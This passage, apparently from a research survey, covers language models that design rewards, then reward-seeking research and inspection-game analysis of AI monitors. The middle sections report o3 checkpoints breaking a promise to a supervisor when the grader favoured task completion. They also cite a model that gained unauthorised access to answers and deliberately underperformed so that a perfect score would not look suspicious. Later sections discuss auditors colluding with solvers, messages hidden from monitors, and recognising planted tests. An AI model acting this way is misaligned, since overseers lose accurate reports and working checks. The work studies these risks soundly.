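This penalty is about 0.2 just above the threshold and 0.001 at $\omega=1.5$, so it shrinks as the object spins faster, when a penalty on speed should grow. Anyone who reads the code can spot this mistake, which would be very hard to find in a reward network with thousands of weights. The loop might never correct it, because it keeps any reward whose agent scores well.

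### Eureka against human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, comparing its rewards with those written by the reinforcement learning researchers who designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed the human-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Their breakdown shows that the 83% (24 tasks) includes ties.

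The training settings favoured the human rewards, since the tasks' designers had tuned those settings for them. But each human reward was compared with the best of up to 400 candidates, which the search had selected using the same $F$ used in the comparison. The human designers may also have cared about things that $F$ doesn't measure. The results are good evidence that the loop can replace much of the trial and error in reward design, but they don't show that GPT-4 understood the tasks better than the experts did.

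Writing 16 candidate rewards and then 16 revisions gave better results than writing 32 first attempts. Starting from a human-written reward also helped on every task where Ma and colleagues tried it, even when that reward was poor. They suggest that people are better at knowing which quantities matter than at combining them into a reward.

Other early methods used different feedback. Alex Place's *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Augmented Reward Functions* appeared in December 2023, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites it as an example of adapting reward models during training. In Text2Reward, people with no expertise watch the trained agent and say what it is doing wrong, according to *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), Sun, Liu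 and colleagues paired a language model that writes the code with an evaluator that supplies the feedback. They tried to reduce the human effort, model queries and repeated training that such feedback loops need.

### Tuning four weights in a racing game

A language model can also leave the code alone and adjust only its weights. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, did this for a car that has to complete laps of a track quickly. Its reward is a weighted sum of $K$ features:

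$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k f_k(s_t,a_t)$$

The four features measure speed, leaving the road, position across the road and alignment with the track. People wrote the features, and OpenAI's o3 chose the weights $w_k$. Its prompt contained the goal in plain language, an explanation of what each weight does and, after the first attempt, all earlier weights with the resulting success rates, speeds and off-road rates. The model had no access to the source code or video of the car. A human expert also chose weights, using the same written information.

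The table shows how often the car completed a lap. The last column is the size of the expert's penalty for leaving the road.

| Round | Success with o3's weights | Success with the expert's weights | Expert's off-road penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback yet) | 12.4% | 0.0% | 1 |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% | 1 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% | 10 |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% | 20 |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% | 50 |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% | 100 |

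Most of o3's improvement came from the first round of feedback. By round 5, its car needed 855 time steps for a successful lap, close to the expert's best of 850. The expert reached a higher success rate than o3 but then raised the off-road penalty too far by doubling it again, and the car ran out of time in 52% of its attempts.

The later changes in o3's column may be due to chance. Afonso and colleagues give error margins of about five percentage points, calculated as if all 250 test drives in a round were independent. But results varied greatly between the five random seeds. In the expert's last round, the standard deviation across seeds was 43 points, so the car must have succeeded in most drives under some seeds and failed in nearly all under others. The jump from 12.4% to 73.6% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 72.4% to 80.4% could easily be. The method was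 tested on only one track with one goal, so it is unclear how well it would work elsewhere.

### Newer loops

A good reward is of little use to an agent that can't observe the information needed to earn it. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra therefore have a language model write both the reward and the program that determines what the agent observes. Their 2026 method, LIMEN, tests the two together by training a policy, then uses the results to revise them.

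The agent in training can itself be a language model. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies reward search to reasoning. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) give each query its own reward. Language-model agents look for a suitable reward model on the internet or write a program that checks the answer, so a translation and a piece of code can be scored differently. RLAR significantly outperformed fixed reward models on RewardBench-V2 and came close to the highest performance possible for such a system. The benchmark tests whether a reward picks out the better response. SoBiRL showed on BeamRider that a reward that is poor at this can still train the better policy, so a high score on the benchmark doesn't guarantee good training.

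### A language model that sets taxes for other language models

In *LLM Economist*, a language model acts as a planner that sets incentives for a whole population, as the planner in the AI Economist did. The language-model planner and its 100 workers are all copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each worker has a written persona, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who dislikes high taxes, and a skill level drawn from US census data. Each worker chooses how many hours to work. Once per simulated tax year, the planner may move each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points. The revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

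Neither the planner nor the workers update their weights. They adapt only by using the prompt, which contains a record of earlier choices and results. The prompt can also include some of the reasoning. In one example, it includes the statement that working less has lowered a worker's utility, so the worker should work more. This adaptation lasts only while the record stays in the prompt, whereas a policy-gradient learner keeps what it has learned in its weights.

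The planner has to give the workers time to respond. With tax years of 8 steps, it reached 62.3% of the best welfare, and with 128 steps it reached 90%. Doubling the year to 256 steps brought no further gain. In the runs with short years, the planner judged each tax schedule before the workers had adjusted to it. These runs had about as many tax years as the others, so fewer chances to revise the rates did not cause the lower welfare. A one-step meta-gradient has a similar problem because it measures the effect of a bonus too early.

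The planner's final schedule raised welfare by 93% compared with US federal rates. A search through small changes to that schedule found one that did about 10% better, so the planner had come close to a good solution without using gradients. However, the 93% gain is weaker evidence about tax policy than it seems. A language model decides whether each worker is satisfied with its taxes, and a tax rate one bracket away from what a worker wants halves that worker's utility. Satisfying workers who had all been dissatisfied would double their utility, so the penalty alone could account for a gain of this size.

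### Trial and error compared with meta-gradients

A language model that designs rewards does not need access to the agent's weights or learning rule. In *LLM Economist*, the workers learn without weight updates, so a meta-gradient cannot be computed, but a planner can still try a tax and observe its effects. The reward can also change abruptly when a condition is met, and the objective can be binary success or failure.

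The loop can also change the reward in large jumps. In the two-action example, a principal that followed the implicit gradient from zero bonus would barely change the bonus. If a designer tries a bonus of 2 instead, one training run shows that the agent switches to C, but trying only 0.2 and 0.5 would reveal almost nothing. The designer also avoids the short-sightedness of LIRPG because it judges the agent after training.

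Each of these trials requires a training run, while LIRPG adjusts thousands of reward parameters at once during a single run. Four hundred trials are affordable for a simulated robot hand, but they would cost $4 million for a model that costs $10,000 to train.

Revisions are also not guaranteed to help, as o3's second round shows. Eureka never replaces its best reward with one that scores lower, but it may fail to find a better one. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that the average candidate fails, so a designer needs several runs to find a good one. Methods such as PARL have convergence proofs, though these rest on demanding assumptions, and there are no comparable proofs for a language model that edits code.

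Eureka also trains a new agent on each candidate reward, so it finds one reward for a whole training run. Adaptive reward models change while the same agent is learning. According to Bahrpeyma, it is still an open question how quickly a reward can change without making the learner unstable. That question would also apply to a language model that revised rewards during training.

### Who states the objective?

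The language model writes the reward, but in most of these systems a person still decides what counts as success. In Eureka, the task designers wrote $F$. In the racing game, a user wrote the goal and the developers chose which statistics to report.

Selection carries a mistake in the objective into the reward. If the fitness function in Singh and colleagues' box experiment had counted open boxes instead of food, the search would have selected rewards that kept the agent from eating. Reading the reward code may not reveal such a mistake, because the code can correctly implement the wrong objective.

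Ma and colleagues, for example, replaced the automatic feedback for a running humanoid robot with a person's written comments on how it moved. When 20 people compared videos of the resulting robot and one trained on Eureka's best original reward, a large majority preferred the new one, although it ran slightly slower. Its gait was safer and more stable, which people cared about but $F$ did not measure. Afonso and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a similar limitation, because the language model can correct only problems that show up in the statistics. A car that swerves all the way round the track but finishes on time would look perfect in those statistics.

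The welfare formula in *LLM Economist* has a less obvious flaw. It divides each worker's utility by that worker's pre-tax income, so that poorer workers count for more. A worker with an income of 100,000 and a utility of 50,000 therefore adds 0.5 to welfare. If a high tax makes the worker cut its income to 50,000 and its utility falls to 40,000, the worker adds 0.8, so the planner's score rises even though the worker is worse off. Pre-tax incomes stayed stable in the experiment, so the planner does not seem to have exploited this flaw, but a more thorough search might.

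LEARN-Opt, the method in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, has the language model derive the performance measures from a description of the system and the task. A person no longer has to write $F$, but this also removes an independent check on the reward. If the model misreads the description, the same error can affect both the reward and the score used to test it.

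## What do these methods assume about the agent being steered?

Each method in the earlier sections works only on agents that respond to rewards as the method assumes. The table lists six assumptions, the methods that depend on them, and the methods that need only weaker ones.

| Assumption | Methods that depend on it | Methods that assume less |
|---|---|---|
| The principal knows the agent's learning rule or can copy it | LIRPG, LIO, MetaGrad, Baumann's planner | HPGD (the agent must end near its optimum), steering of no-regret learners (regret must grow slowly), the AI Economist, Eureka |
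| The principal observes the agent's actions and rewards | LIO, MetaGrad | Ivanov and colleagues' contracts (it sees only outcomes), Yorulmaz and Başar (it infers payoffs from play) |
| The agent accepts every reward | All | None |
| The agent does not foresee the scheme and play against it | Nearly all | *Learning to Lead* (the agent must be less patient than the principal) |
| The principal can measure its objective | All | None, though in LEARN-Opt a language model writes the measure |
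| The reward changes slowly enough for the agent to adapt | LIRPG, LIO, MetaGrad, retrained reward models | Eureka (each reward gets a new agent) |

### Knowing how the agent learns

A principal that copies the agent's learning step can copy it wrongly. Suppose its copy of the two-action agent learns ten times as fast as the real one. If the bonus is free, this does little harm, because the meta-gradient still has the right sign. If the principal pays for the bonus, each unit seems to change the agent about ten times as much as it does, so the principal may pay for bonuses that aren't worth it. The error can be larger if the copy is the wrong kind of learner. A policy-gradient learner shifts gradually, whereas a mean-based learner that has long done well with D would ignore the bonus for many rounds and then switch.

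Decentralised LIO needs the recipient's observations, actions and rewards to build its copy of the recipient. An agent can reward another rationally with less information. For example, an employer can pay for a finished project without watching the work, as in Ivanov and colleagues' contracts, although it then has to pay more. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that decentralised LIO requires nothing extra because anyone who rewards another agent rationally needs the same information.

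### Refusing a reward

None of these methods lets the agent refuse a reward. In the MetaGrad paper, Yang and colleagues come close to justifying this when they write that an agent's reward function completely represents its preferences and already includes the incentive. Such an agent has no other preferences that could lead it to refuse.

That is true of a program in a simulation, but the program's owner may want something else and can edit the code that adds up its rewards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a LIO agent exploited an ordinary learner. If that learner had an owner who could not use the incentives, the owner would do better to block them.

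An owner can also resist steering by blocking only part of each reward. If the owner of the two-action agent halves every incoming reward, the principal has to give 2 instead of 1 to make C as good as D. If the owner counts only a third, the principal has to give 3, which is its whole gain. The LIO and MetaGrad experiments include no agents whose owners can block or reduce rewards, so they don't show how well learned incentives would work on them.

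### Holding out for more

An agent that understands the scheme can also accept rewards selectively. Suppose the principal tests incentives in batches of ten rounds, as in Helou's method, and offers the two-action agent 1.5 for C. Accepting would earn the agent 0.5 more per round than D, so refusing for the whole batch loses it 5. But if the refusal raises the lasting incentive from 1.1 to 2.1, the agent recovers that loss within five more rounds and comes out ahead after that.

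A policy-gradient learner would be unlikely to discover this trick, because the benefit comes in later episodes. The simple learners in most of these experiments are easy to steer partly because they can't take later episodes into account.

Economists usually deal with strategic agents by requiring incentive compatibility, meaning that an agent does best by revealing its true preferences. Yang and colleagues do not require this for MetaGrad. They argue that everyone in a social dilemma may already know the payoffs, and that an agent whose reward keeps changing has no fixed preferences to hide. But the agent in the example gains by refusing even if the principal knows that D is worth 1 to it, provided the principal sets its offers by watching what the agent accepts.

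Language models can reason about how others will judge their results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case Anthropic documented in which its model Claude Mythos got unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An agent that can do this could also misrepresent what it would accept.

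### Changing the reward too fast

Frequent changes to the incentive can cancel each other out. Suppose the principal alternates between ten rounds with a bonus of 2 and ten rounds with none, and the two-action agent starts with a 50 percent probability of picking C and a step size of 0.1. That probability rises to about 56 percent and falls back for as long as the principal keeps alternating. A constant bonus of 2 would raise it to 90 percent in about 130 rounds.

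Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a designer should ideally let the agents finish learning under each incentive function before judging it, but they update after a single step because waiting would take far too much experience. They add that when the planner is an ordinary reinforcement learner, it becomes one more changing part of an environment that was already hard to learn in.

### Does the agent learn to care about the grader?

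The principal also has to measure whether the agent's behaviour serves the principal's objective, which is harder if the agent behaves well only when it expects to be scored. In the policy-gradient formula, the reward only scales the weight update, so the agent doesn't need to know that a reward exists or who sets it. But a language model has been trained on text about reinforcement learning and can infer that something is grading its answers. Training may then strengthen a general habit of guessing what the grader will reward.

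Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor. A reward-seeker might value approval for itself or only as a way to protect another goal, for example by avoiding further training.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. The simulated boat that learned to spin in circles for points hacked its reward without having any concept of reward. A model that could cheat on its unit tests, but refrains because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without hacking. It behaves as the developer wanted, but its behaviour may change once it expects no one to check.

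To tell such a model from one that wants to help, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents, about 20 million tokens for each copy. One copy read that the grader prefers a coding style, such as double quotes, while users prefer the alternative. The other copy read the reverse. Both then wrote code. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses double quotes and $R_2$ is how often the second does, the measure is

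$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The documents describe what each party wants but not how an AI behaves, so the model has no such behavior to imitate.

The second party is necessary because a model can assume that one party shares another's preference. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues taught models the preference of only one party. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favors one style, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. It therefore appeared to be following EU law.

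They trained the beliefs into the model because a model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A prompt-based test would have counted this as loyalty to users.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

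### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They made 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against every other party, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

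Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then needed that tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
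|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The gap grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. In a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

The rise might instead occur because later checkpoints absorb documents better. The flat results for the other parties don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and leadership would show no gap however well it had learned the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise. The evidence still comes from a single run, and the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released.

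Someone reading the models' reasoning would probably have missed the trend. On evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints all mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but their behaviour varied much more. Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

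Training a model to hack its reward also made it more sensitive to the grader. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in another open model, Kimi K2.5.

A principal can steer a reward-seeker more quickly but rely on it less. The ordinary two-action agent drifts back slowly after the bonus stops, but a reward-seeker could switch as soon as it concluded that the bonus had ended. A meta-gradient would not capture this switch, because it accounts only for changes to the weights.

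### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can spread a trait that it never directly rewards. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average level of the trait, $w$ is how strongly selection favours each response, and $\bar w$ is the average of $w$. In a simulation, a policy trained with GRPO was rewarded only for the quality of its actions. Traits that tended to accompany better actions still became more common, and traits that tended to accompany poor actions became rarer. A trait could not spread if no response displayed it.

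A trait's starting frequency therefore affects how long it takes to become common. If its log-odds rise by 0.05 at each step, a trait present in 1% of responses reaches 50% after about 92 steps, while one present in 0.01% needs about 184. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used starting frequency and reward advantage to predict whether training would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour under different reward functions. A related formula, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted reward gains in 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains. Developers could use such measurements to check a reward before training on it.

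In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues develop a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make traits more or less common, and they confirm it empirically across several reinforcement learning pipelines.

More varied training may make a model more likely to seek reward, according to a hypothesis in *Physics of RL*. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. With ten environments, about 100 updates reinforce a trick that works in only one of them. With 500 environments, only two do. If what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others, all 1,000 updates reinforce a habit that raises reward everywhere in both cases. *Physics of RL* supports the hypothesis with a toy mathematical model in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate,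 even if it is very rare at the start. The variety needed follows roughly a power law in the starting probability of reward-seeking.

The o3 results don't test this hypothesis, since they compare stages of one run rather than runs with different amounts of variety. Doing what the user wants also works in many environments, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over helpfulness. The outcome also depends on which behaviour is more common at the start and how often the grader rewards something users don't want.

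Developers can influence that last factor with inoculation prompting, in which they tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so taking it no longer conflicts with their instructions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cites this technique as one reason it is far from certain that training will produce models that pursue reward or something similar. Højmark and colleagues agree that the technique helps but note that it can still generalise badly.

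### What would count against the worry

The best evidence would be a long reinforcement learning run that changed a model's behaviour without making it more sensitive to the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, provides one small result of this kind. It repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and the effect did not appear. This is evidence against the idea that such training always produces reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence about o3, because the models and their training differ in many ways, and the small change in Kimi K2.5 had already suggested that models vary.

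Good behaviour can also generalise beyond the situations used in training. OpenAI researchers trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction, and the models also improved on other alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with 100 steps of GRPO, but the effects were much weaker on other models. They suggest that their synthetic data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

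These improvements are encouraging, but a competent reward-seeker would also do well on tests of truthfulness. Running Højmark and colleagues' test before and after this training would be more informative. If the model became more honest without its honesty depending more on what it thought the grader wanted, the training would have changed its behaviour in the way most reward-design methods assume.

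### Telling an agent about an incentive

A principal can also describe the reward in a language model's prompt instead of training on it. The workers in *LLM Economist* respond to taxes this way. The incentive works only if the model takes the description into account, treats it as true and already tends to pursue what it offers. Training on the reward requires none of these conditions, because the update changes the weights regardless of how the model would respond to the description.

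Promising an agent a reward may do little to improve its performance. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested two language models on 60 office-style tasks with checkable results, in 240 runs. Incentive language in the prompt had no detectable effect on success ($p=0.62$). Changing the resources the agent received raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su argues that an incentive must depend on verified results and must change what the agent can do or what it receives.

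The experiment compares encouragement with extra resources, so the improvement doesn't show that the agents were more motivated. More computing can help even an agent that is indifferent to rewards. The extra computing was also poor value here, because it raised the cost to 4.8 times the original. At that rate, even perfect success gives about 0.21 successes for the original cost, compared with 0.60 before.

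Su's result is compatible with the strong response of the late o3 checkpoint. Su measured whether models succeeded at tasks they were already attempting, and promising a bonus doesn't give a model a skill it lacks. Højmark and colleagues gave the model a choice between two things it could already do, and its belief about the grader affected which one it chose. They instilled that belief by training the model on documents, without rewarding either choice. A developer who trains a model on text about how its graders work may therefore change its behaviour even if the reward stays the same.

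## Why is rewarding a monitor a different problem?

A principal that cannot check every answer can train a second agent, called a monitor or auditor, to do the checking. The monitor needs its own reward, and the obvious choice is to reward it for each fault it finds. In the two-action example, a large enough bonus on C made the agent choose C. But a larger bonus for finding faults can change the behaviour of the agent being monitored while the monitor checks exactly as often as before.

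### The inspection game

Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. One player may break a rule, and another may spend resources to check. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues apply it to a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor. The solver behaves well with probability $p$ and otherwise cheats, for instance by giving a persuasive but wrong answer. The auditor checks with probability $q$, and in the basic model a check always reveals whether the solver cheated.

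Cheating gives the solver an extra gain $m$. RLHF, for example, may have taught it to prefer a plausible guess to an admission of doubt. If the auditor catches the solver, the solver's reward is lower by $D$, so the solver does better by behaving well when

$$qD>m$$

The auditor earns $c$ for catching a fault, loses $f$ for a false alarm, which means auditing a good answer, and pays $k$ for every audit. Auditing is worthwhile when

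$$(1-p)\,c-p\,f>k$$

Suppose the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating, and a catch is worth more than an audit costs. Neither player can then settle on one action. If the solver always behaves, the auditor does better to stop auditing. Once it stops, the solver does better to cheat, which makes auditing worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, each player mixes its two actions in the proportions that leave the other with no preference:

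$$q^*=\frac mD,\qquad p^*=\frac{c-k}{c+f}$$

Suppose the penalty gap $D$ is 2 and the solver gains 0.5 by cheating. The auditor gains 1 per catch, loses 1 per false alarm and loses 0.2 in effort per audit. The auditor then audits 25% of the time, so the solver loses an average of 0.5 by cheating, which equals its gain. The solver behaves well 40% of the time and cheats the other 60%, so the auditor gains an average of 0.6 per audit from catches, which equals its average loss of 0.4 from false alarms plus 0.2 in effort.

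| Payoffs | Audits | Good behaviour | Faults that no audit catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 40% | 45% of answers |
| Penalty gap doubled to 4 | 12.5% | 40% | 52.5% |
| Catch reward raised to 3 | 25% | 70% | 22.5% |

Doubling the penalty halves the auditing and doesn't change the solver's behaviour, so more faults get through. Tripling the catch reward improves the solver's behaviour, but the auditor audits no more often and makes half as many catches. This is because, in the equations, the audit rate depends only on the solver's payoffs, and the solver's behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

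This is the paradox of penalties, which the political scientist George Tsebelis set out in articles from 1989 and 1990. He blamed the usual intuition on a "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of treating a responsive opponent as part of nature.

The catch reward is effective, but it has to grow steeply to make the solver behave well more often. In the example, it has to reach 23 for the solver to behave well 95% of the time, and 119 for 99%.

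Agarwal and colleagues point out that training does not generally move agents towards the equilibrium, so they may never reach it. If the solver and the auditor are policy-gradient learners with a step size of 1 and start close to the equilibrium, they circle it. Each cycle takes about 70 updates and is about a third wider than the last. A heavier penalty therefore improves the solver's behaviour only until the auditor learns that there is less to catch.

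### People respond to penalties more than the theory says

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced a laboratory design for testing the paradox. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reported experiments with 196 people in Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half of them could then steal from one another. Each theft gave the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. Each potential thief had an inspector, who could pay 5 points to check and received 10 for detecting a theft. The penalty was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for another 15, and some sessions reversed the order.

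In theory, the heavier penalty should cut inspections from 83% to 20% and leave thefts at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, but thefts fell too, and the penalty affected thefts more strongly than inspections. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because their reasoning is limited. When inspectors don't cut back enough after the penalty rises, theft stays unprofitable.

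Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the catch reward on 200 people and found a similar double effect. Stronger incentives for inspectors reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also led to more inspections, which the theory does not predict. In practice, an incentive seems to affect both the person who receives it and that person's opponent.

The paradox also depends on who pays the fines and bonuses and who receives them. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) starts from the prediction that fines reduce violations but bonuses for compliance increase them. In its experiment, fines did deter violations. Both predicted effects can occur in the solver and auditor example. If the auditor's catch reward rises in step with the penalty, doubling both raises good behaviour from 40% to 60%. If the auditor has to pay a bonus of 0.5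 whenever it audits a good answer, auditing becomes less attractive and good behaviour drops to 32%.

Nosenzo and colleagues also studied employers who inspected the same employees repeatedly. Rewards and sanctions reduced shirking equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection, but rewards were more effective when employers could use them without inspecting.

These results are good evidence against applying the equilibrium formula directly to people, but they are less reassuring about trained agents. A human inspector has little time in thirty rounds to discover that checking is no longer worthwhile, whereas a model in training may go through thousands of updates.

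### When better-paid inspectors allow more violations

The catch reward helped in the solver–auditor example because the auditor took the solver's behaviour as given. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) instead makes the inspector a Stackelberg leader, who commits to an inspection rate before the other side responds. Stronger incentives to enforce the law then lead to more violations.

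A small change to the example shows how this can happen. Suppose the auditor also loses 1 for every fault it misses and announces its audit rate in advance. If the rate is slightly above 25%, the solver never cheats, so every audit is a false alarm and the auditor loses about 0.3 per answer. If the rate is slightly below 25%, the solver always cheats, and the auditor catches about a quarter of the faults and loses 1 for each of the rest.

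| Catch reward | Auditor's payoff if it deters cheating | Auditor's payoff if it allows cheating | What a committed auditor does | Good behaviour if neither side commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | −0.55 | Deters all cheating | 60% |
| 3 | −0.30 | −0.05 | Allows all cheating | 76% |

Raising the reward for catching a fault improves behaviour in one model and ruins it in the other, where the auditor commits to an audit rate. That auditor takes into account that auditing reduces the number of faults left to catch. If each catch is valuable enough, it prefers a rate that lets faults continue.

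An auditor may not need the power to commit to an inspection rate. Andreozzi (2010), in *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, studied a forward-looking inspector facing a population of short-sighted offenders over a long period, and found that this inspector does as well as one who can commit. An ordinary policy-gradient auditor does not plan ahead like this, but methods such as LOLA train agents to anticipate how others will learn. An auditor trained that way and rewarded for each cheat it catches would have a reason to let the solver learn to cheat.

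### Who checks the checker?

In 1974, the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler considered two ways to pay enforcers. As quoted in *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), one "penalizes malfeasance and other signs of weak enforcement", and the other, which they preferred, "rewards success". According to the 2021 paper, the best policy balances the two. Heavier penalties for wrongful arrest reduce wrongful arrests but allow more crime. Penalties that are too light lead to careless investigations, which also weaken deterrence.

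The effect of careless investigations appears in a version of the solver–auditor model in which audits make mistakes. Suppose an audit condemns a fraction $u$ of the cheating answers it examines and a fraction $v$ of the good ones. Behaving well now protects the solver only partly, so deterring it takes an audit rate of

$$\frac{m}{(u-v)\,D}$$

With $u=0.9$ and $v=0.3$, the audit rate needed to deter cheating in the example rises from 25% to about 42%. If audits flag good and bad answers equally often, no audit rate deters cheating.

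The principal also has to know whether the monitor is succeeding. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) analyses an authority that sees only how many offenders its monitor detects. A low count may mean that strict monitoring has deterred nearly everyone or that the monitor hardly looks. For example, suppose the share of people who cheat is one minus the audit rate. If the monitor audits 20% of people, 80% cheat and it catches 16% of the population. If it audits 80%, only 20% cheat and it again catches 16%. Pay based on catches is the same in both cases, so a monitor that dislikes the work audits 20%.

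Buechel and Muehlheusser prove that when several levels of monitoring look the same to the authority, it can get only the lowest of them. A harsher punishment can then weaken deterrence, because it lowers the highest level of monitoring the authority can get. If the monitor has strong reasons of its own to stop offences, the authority can instead get only high levels of monitoring, and paying more per detection reduces monitoring and increases misbehaviour.

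A monitor may also collude with the solver. Jean Tirole's 1986 article on hierarchies made collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise a standard subject in economics. In the example, a report of cheating lowers the solver's reward by 2 and raises the auditor's by 1, so both gain if the solver transfers 1.5 to the auditor in exchange for silence. To prevent this, the principal has to make the auditor's reward for a catch at least as large as the solver's penalty. If the principal raises the penalty, it therefore has to raise the catch reward too, or bribery becomes more attractive.

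Two models in training can bribe each other only if they can transfer reward. LIO lets a model do this, so a solver with a LIO incentive function could learn to reward its auditor for staying silent. Language models may also collude without transferring reward, for example through messages hidden in ordinary text, a risk that Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge.

### Planted faults and random reviews

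David Rahman's 2012 article *But who will monitor the monitor?* proposes testing the monitor with violations that the principal has deliberately arranged, so that monitoring stays worthwhile even when no real violations remain. If 5% of the answers in the example contain planted faults, a catch reward just over 23 makes auditing worthwhile even if the solver never cheats. The same reward achieved 95% good behaviour before, but now the principal already knows about the faults in the other 5% of answers.

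Planted faults have to resemble real ones. Language models sometimes recognise tests, and an auditor that can do so could catch every planted fault and ignore the real ones.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest random review as a related safeguard. A more expensive judge, such as a human or a debate between models, examines every answer the auditor flags and a random fraction $\rho$ of those it passes. Neither agent knows which answers the judge will review. If the judge finds a fault that the auditor missed, both agents can lose reward, so the auditor gains nothing by never flagging.

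The auditor cannot reduce this review rate, so the paradox of penalties does not apply to it. If the auditor never flags anything and the judge makes no mistakes, a review rate of 5% deters the solver in the example once the penalty gap exceeds 10. However, the principal's estimate of how well the pair is performing becomes noisier. The principal has to give a weight of 20 to each reviewed answer that the auditor passed, so a few unusual answers can shift the estimate.

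The protocol still depends on the judge. If the judge errs more often on the answers that reach it, or if the auditor flags good answers more than bad ones, the solver may do better by cheating. These rates can also change as the two agents learn.

### How much power should a biased monitor have?

A monitor that helps set the solver's reward can steer the solver towards its own preferences. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) examine how much of this power to give the monitor. In their model, the right action is a number $z$ between 0 and 1. A strong agent observes $z$ but would prefer $z+b$. A weak monitor cannot observe $z$, but it knows the agent's bias $b$, perhaps from reading the agent's reasoning. The monitor has its own bias $w$ and would prefer $z+w$. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the one it prefers.

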